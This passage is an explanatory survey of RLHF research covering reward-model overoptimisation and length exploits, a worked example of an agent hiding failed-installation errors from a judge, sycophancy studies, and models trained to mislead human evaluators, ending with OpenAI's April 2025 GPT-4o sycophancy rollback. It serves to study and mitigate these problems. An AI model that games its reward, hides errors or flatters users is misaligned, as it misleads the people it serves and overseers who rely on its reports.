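All four studies found that people preferred the trained models, and two presented this as a reason for companies to adopt the method. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, OpenAI would gain more from further work of this kind than from training larger models. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to release a model without this training. The researchers wanted AI systems to do what people intend, but the same results also made the systems easier to sell.

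ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI trained partly with RLHF, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. Some people concerned with AI safety concluded that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial success and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

Paul Christiano, who had led the team behind the 2020 summarisation study, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expects simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people can't easily judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system might behave well only until it is too late to correct it. He doesn't claim that RLHF makes advanced AI safe, but argues that researchers had to solve the simple problem before they could work productively on these harder ones. Before 2017, many people he spoke to thought that training on costly human judgements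 was impractical. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, depend on the same techniques.

In the discussion below the essay, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of that effect. In Christiano's view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, the underlying model was much better than the original GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

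That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the available comparisons can't settle it. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on answers that people had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning on a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. One commenter who had tried both the older model and ChatGPT found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. But the models may also have differed in their other training data.

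The critic also cited Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose behaviour he thought made it unfit to sell. He treated it as an example of a chatbot trained without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The InstructGPT results are better evidence, and they partly support both sides. Supervised fine-tuning alone clearly improved on GPT-3, but judges preferred the model that was also trained with RLHF.

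Even if the critic's figure of $10 billion is right, the effect on the pace of AI may have been small, though all the estimates here are informed guesses at best. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic replied that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards advanced AI than most other investment, and so should count for perhaps three to five times as much.

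Christiano also argued, in a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that others at OpenAI would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Another commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to happen anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, and if it wasn't, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has effects of its own, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a fair reply, but the point about timing also applies to the acceleration, since releasing a product a year earlier matters too.

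A separate objection is that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to avoid answers that look bad may still give answers that are bad in ways judges miss. Christiano accepts that this can happen, but points out that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also make the problem easier to study by using weak judges on purpose and having stronger ones check the results.

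In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including RLHF and early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He still thought highly of RLHF, but believed that people overestimate the difference in behavior between models trained with it and models trained in other ways.

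## When the agent exploits errors in the learned reward

A reward model approximates the true reward, and an agent that trains on it for long enough tends to find behaviour that the model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called *overoptimisation*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

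Two other faults can look like overoptimisation. A badly fitted reward model predicts the judge's answers poorly from the start, so its loss on held-out comparisons is high. A mistaken judge gives wrong answers and a well-fitted reward model reproduces them, as when judges favoured summaries that copied the source. In overoptimisation, the judge may be right about every pair and the reward model accurate on all the data collected so far. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write cheerful stories produced "easily easily easily!", which probably scored highly because the comparisons contained nothing like it.

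### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers have to measure the true reward many times during training to see it fall, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

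They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, another name for the rejection sampling that Bai and colleagues used, where n is the number of answers the reward model chooses from. Best-of-n changes no weights, but the selected answers still differ from typical ones, by a KL divergence of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fit the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

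- best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the initial rise, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls the gain back down. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n gives the following results:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
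| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2.5 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. With these values, reaching zero would take about 200 billion samples per question, so the computation needed for sampling limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

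Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

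Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

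Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average. The score overestimates the answer's quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data, where a higher score no longer reliably indicates a better answer. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but extra text may stop helping beyond a certain length.

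Their set-up leaves out the judge's mistakes, since the gold model is right by definition. The gold and small reward models also come from the same family of networks and may share errors, so the gap between a reward model and real people could be wider than the gap between a reward model and the gold model.

### Low error on average, large losses after training

A small example shows how an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer.

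| Kind of answer | Share under the reference policy | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 5 | −5 |

The reward model is wrong only about nonsense answers. On the reference policy's answers, its average error is 0.01 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.82. Only about one pair in 500 contains a nonsense answer, so a test on ordinary pairs would hardly detect the fault. But a policy that maximises the model's score always writes nonsense and gets a true reward of −5, when it could have got 1.

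With the KL-penalised objective used for language models, the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty, β:

| Penalty (β) | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 4.34 | −4.06 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true reward first improves and then collapses.

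In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a substitute for the true reward reasonable if the two correlate on the behaviour of some base policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a substitute and getting less true reward than the base policy earned. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable substitute for short commutes because the two correlate in ordinary traffic. But as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, cars can also raise the average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp, which delays the drivers stuck behind them. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown of correlation in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

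Requiring a reward model that no policy could exploit would not help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward function unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower that of the true reward function. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a substitute is unhackable only when either it or the true reward function is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn. The practical question is therefore how far one can optimise a given reward model.

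Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, but accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while the reward model has to score whatever the current policy writes.

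### Rewarding length

The best-documented exploit in language models is writing longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

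| Data | Average length before training | After training | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the increase on Stack, partly because the answers there were already close to the maximum length.

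The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 56 percent of comparisons, while the model trained on the real reward model did so in 58 percent. On the other two datasets, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model. Language models, not people, made these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers on WebGPT won only 48 percent of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on the length rule. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters. Padding an answer with repetition moves the model far from the reference policy, so it may have had to add descriptive detail instead.

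The preferences leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward model exaggerated this, and its scores on WebGPT had a 0.72 correlation with length. Balancing the data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one removed the correlation, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. The bias towards length is hard to remove because length is partly a sign of quality, since longer answers often contain more information.

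### Staying close to the reference policy

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that it worked like stopping training early. With or without the penalty, a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point earned the same gold reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

A stronger penalty also limits real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average length of the WebGPT answers fell from 230 tokens to 120, but they were preferred to the answers from standard training in only 45 percent of comparisons.

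More fundamentally, a small KL divergence doesn't always limit the harm. A reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its answers are no better than before.

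Suppose the probability that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the share of answers above 1,000 to 1 percent adds at least 10 to its average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Favoring even rarer, higher-scoring answers requires less divergence for a similar gain. Raising the share of answers above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

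Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so unlikely under the language model that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two reward models tested, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

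The proof implies that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues saw them get worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might judge excellent and terrible answers correctly but make large errors about middling ones. The highest scores would then go to overrated middling answers, and choosing more strictly by score would select more of them, even if the errors were light-tailed.

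Setting upper and lower limits on the reward rules out extreme scores, but it can misrepresent the goal if the true reward varies enormously. For example, a trading program might receive the same minimum reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the reward but change the penalty, replacing the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which adds up (new share − old share)² / old share. In the example with three kinds of answer, weakening the KL penalty to β = 1 raised good answers from 50 to 68 percent and nonsense from 0.1 to 7.4 percent. The KL divergence penalizes these two increases about equally, adding 0.21 for good answers and 0.32 for nonsense. The chi-squared divergence adds 0.06 for good answers and 5.3 for nonsense, so it penalizes the increase in nonsense about 85 times as much.

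Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as its choice of actions, because a few slightly different actions can lead to entirely new situations. This version led to more true reward than a penalty on actions alone in all of their environments. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the Rényi divergence in a related way, and proves that it prevents unlimited inflation of the score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Any such penalty still depends on a reference policy that behaves acceptably.

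### Several reward models

An ensemble can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with a single reward model. If five networks, fitted to different samples of the comparisons, score an answer 5, 4, −3, 0 and −1, the average is 1, and the disagreement suggests that the data contain little information about such answers. A more cautious method is to subtract a penalty for the disagreement or use the lowest score. In the grid world of McKinney and colleagues, averaging five networks alone removed the false peaks.

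An ensemble helps only if its networks make different mistakes. If the better answer was consistently the longer one in the comparisons, every network can learn to reward length, and they will all give a high score to an answer that is far too long. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that ensembles need a lot of computation and do not address the cause of the problem. It proposes a single reward model that relies on a few separate features and estimates its own uncertainty.

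### Fresh comparisons

New judgements address the cause more directly, because they cover the answers that the policy has learned to give. Frozen reward models had failed in some Atari games where online feedback succeeded, and Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit for language models. Suppose developers divide training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the total gain is

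gain = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

which is b × d × ln k more than with a single reward model. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. But the formula also implies that the highest achievable gain is proportional to the number of rounds, which can't be true indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short, and they did not test it. It also assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, so each round needs enough new comparisons.

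Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's answers helps much less. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of those 2M answers is at most about σ × √(2 × ln 2M) better than the average, so no method can gain more than that. A policy at a KL divergence of K from the original also can't gain more than σ × √(2K). The policy could still gain from moving further until the two limits meet, when K is roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. After that, more optimisation brings only the risk of exploiting errors. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raises the first limit by only about 37 percent.

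Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the data fit both about equally well. The data did rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and no people took part. They also collected all comparisons in advance, so their results show slow growth from more data of the same kind, but not what fresh comparisons would add.

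Another proposal is to update the reward model without waiting for new judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model's internal activations were clearly different when it was exploiting the reward model, and they changed during training. The method therefore gives the reward model access to these activations and keeps adapting it to them. This may help the reward model detect that the language model has changed, but new judgements are still needed to find out whether people like the result.

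### Correcting, coarsening and debiasing the reward

Other methods change the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a correction to a hand-written reward. The correction tends to lower the reward, because most known exploits involve behaviour that the reward overvalues. This preference for lowering rewards weakens over the rounds, so the program can still learn where the reward undervalues something.

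Coarsening reward scores removes distinctions that a reward model shouldn't make. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers. Of these, one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others, and if the differences follow a pattern such as style or fame, the policy can learn to exploit it.

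Their method scores each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off to measure how much the score fluctuates. It then groups answers whose scores are too close to tell apart and gives each group a single reward. In a test that mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style, training on the raw scores greatly increased style and reduced compliance, while training on the grouped scores preserved compliance. In a more realistic test on instructions and mathematics, Viswanathan and colleagues report that grouping was never significantly worse than the raw scores and often much better. But grouping can't correct a wrong order. At best it would put Farah and Sock in the same group, and Djokovic would still be far ahead of both.

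Debiasing targets a known fault in the reward model, such as a preference for longer responses. The simplest version subtracts a penalty for each token, but Singhal and colleagues found that training with such a penalty failed on two of three data sets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a possibly nonlinear curve to the relation between length and reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from changing how the reward model is trained than from a length penalty.

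*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts while the reward model is training. A program rewrites the preferred answer in each pair with different formatting, wording or tone but the same content. If this changes the reward model's score a lot, the pair gets less weight in training. On the hardest part of a standard test, this raised the accuracy of a reward model with 4 billion parameters from 41.3 to 50.0 percent. Weights calculated once before training lowered it to 38.5 percent, presumably because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts. The researchers did not train a policy with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is harder to exploit.

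Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, with four runs per setting.

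Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or made the policy worse, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The outcome depends on answers that the policy will write only after training on the corrected reward. They examined 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend training at least two different policies on the corrected reward, then checking their answers for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and flattery.

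## When the judge is mistaken or misled

A reward model that predicts the judge perfectly will still teach the wrong behaviour if the judge's answers are wrong. OpenAI had this problem in 2017 with a robot hand trained to grasp an object. Judges watched through a camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge.

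The same problem can arise in any task where three conditions hold:

1. Training makes behaviour more common when the judge approves of it.
2. The judge's approval depends on what the judge can perceive and check.
3. Behaviour that looks right is easier to learn than behaviour that is right.

Training then favours behaviour that looks right to the judge. The robot hand needed no concept of a camera or a judge to learn such behaviour, because training reinforced the movements the judge preferred in comparisons.

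One can resist this conclusion by denying any of several premises. If developers also reward something other than approval, such as whether a program passes its tests, approval alone no longer decides what training reinforces. If judges allow for what they can't see, their approval no longer depends only on appearances. The white lines worked differently, by making it harder for incorrect behavior to look correct.

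### A judge who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical version of the argument. A trajectory s has a true total reward G(s), but the judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has to guess what happened. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the judge assigns to trajectory s′ after seeing observation o. The total reward that s appears to have is then

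G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers every trajectory s′ that the judge considers possible. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge compares these apparent totals according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant, and the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

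In one example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, and a failed one is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure hidden this way is worth −6 because the user dislikes hidden errors.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When an installation fails and the failure is hidden, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, as it would if the agent had stopped there. A judge who thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A failure with a visible error message has a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look better by 2, although it is actually worse by 1.

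| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, which makes its behaviour look better because the judge overestimates it by more. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

A judge who is suspicious enough can prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors is no longer worthwhile once the judge, on seeing such a log, puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or 83 percent. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure.

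But a judge's suspicion can also mislead the agent. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. A judge who is 90 percent sure that the log leaves out a failure values this at −4.4. Trying CUDA with visible errors averages −2.5, which is worse than stopping but looks better to this judge. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*.

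They prove that if training on such a judge's comparisons leads to a policy that is not truly the best, at least one of these two faults is present. The proof relies on a simple identity:

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy looks better to the judge than the best policy but is actually worse, the judge must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy.

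If a program knew what the judge believes about unseen events, it could correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In simulations, this correction produced the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, shown in the table, the agent continued to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes, and the program can overvalue success with suppressed messages. In practice, the program would also have to learn each judge's beliefs, which may differ. Lang and colleagues mention the more practical option of combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones from people who see everything.

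### Agreeing with the user

Someone who judges a chatbot can usually read the whole answer but may not know whether it is true. A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues use the term *sycophancy* for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which newer models have since replaced. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy dropped by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to have written it.

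To find out whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted the judges' choices from these features with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a judge would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Judges also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both honesty and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

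Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score answers that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed. Agreement scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

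The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's question, so flattery doesn't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and could not always tell which of two convincing answers was true. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Training can amplify a small bias of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when this happens. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement becomes more or less common depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward in the model's answers before reinforcement learning. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and judges prefer these answers 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry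 formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With the KL-penalised objective, the best policy agrees 55 percent of the time at β = 1, but 88 percent at β = 0.1.

Results from real models are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Yet when they used the same reward model to select the best of several answers from another model, two forms decreased. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

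In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models with only pretraining rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, while every version with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that something in the later training teaches models to give in. But that training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimisation, so the result doesn't show that human comparisons are the cause.

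Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the answers. A user may see politeness or reasonable deference in an answer that a benchmark counts as sycophantic. This is a fair criticism of tests that count apologies or measure how positive an assistant's feedback is. It matters less when an assistant replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, since the user is misinformed however they perceive the answer.

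### Training that misleads its judges

Sharma and colleagues had to prompt a model to write persuasive falsehoods. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether RLHF would produce them without such prompting. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct decisions.

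For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a trial had shown that judges relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
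|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 percentage points with the Chatbot Arena reward. In the first setting, judges ended up wrong more often than chance.

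The judges tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test a judge wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that uses a model's internal activations to detect deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

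These results are best cited alongside *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who examined the code and found that the training program had cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. The policy therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

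Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full text and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. The researchers accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but deny that seeming correct is easier than being correct when the model has the information it needs.

Their evidence is also limited because they repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. In the programming task, about 30 percent of problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this and similar faults accounted for most of the effect.

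Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose to simulate people who don't have time to check long sources. This is a reasonable defence, since 5,000 tokens are roughly 3,700 words, about five times what most people can read in three minutes, but it doesn't justify shortening the passage for the policy. They reply that such shortening is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

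The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the model usually can't find the correct answer. Under those conditions, training produced arguments that fooled real people. How often this happens in ordinary training depends on how many questions a model can't answer, which the experiment doesn't measure.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. These results show that approval and misleading language increased together, but not that the language caused the higher ratings.

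### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid judges from a product's users, and say that users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour. The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product involves users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an updated version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

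OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included using fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

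This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own product. The company described no test that removed one change at a time, so the ratings may have contributed a lot or a little. If the assessment is right, other rewards can counteract approval only while they have enough weight.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user ratings look good.

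In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and receives enthusiastic encouragement. The user can rate the answer immediately but may not find out for months whether the advice was good. Showing the judge more of the answer wouldn't help, because the relevant information doesn't exist yet.

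### Giving the judge help

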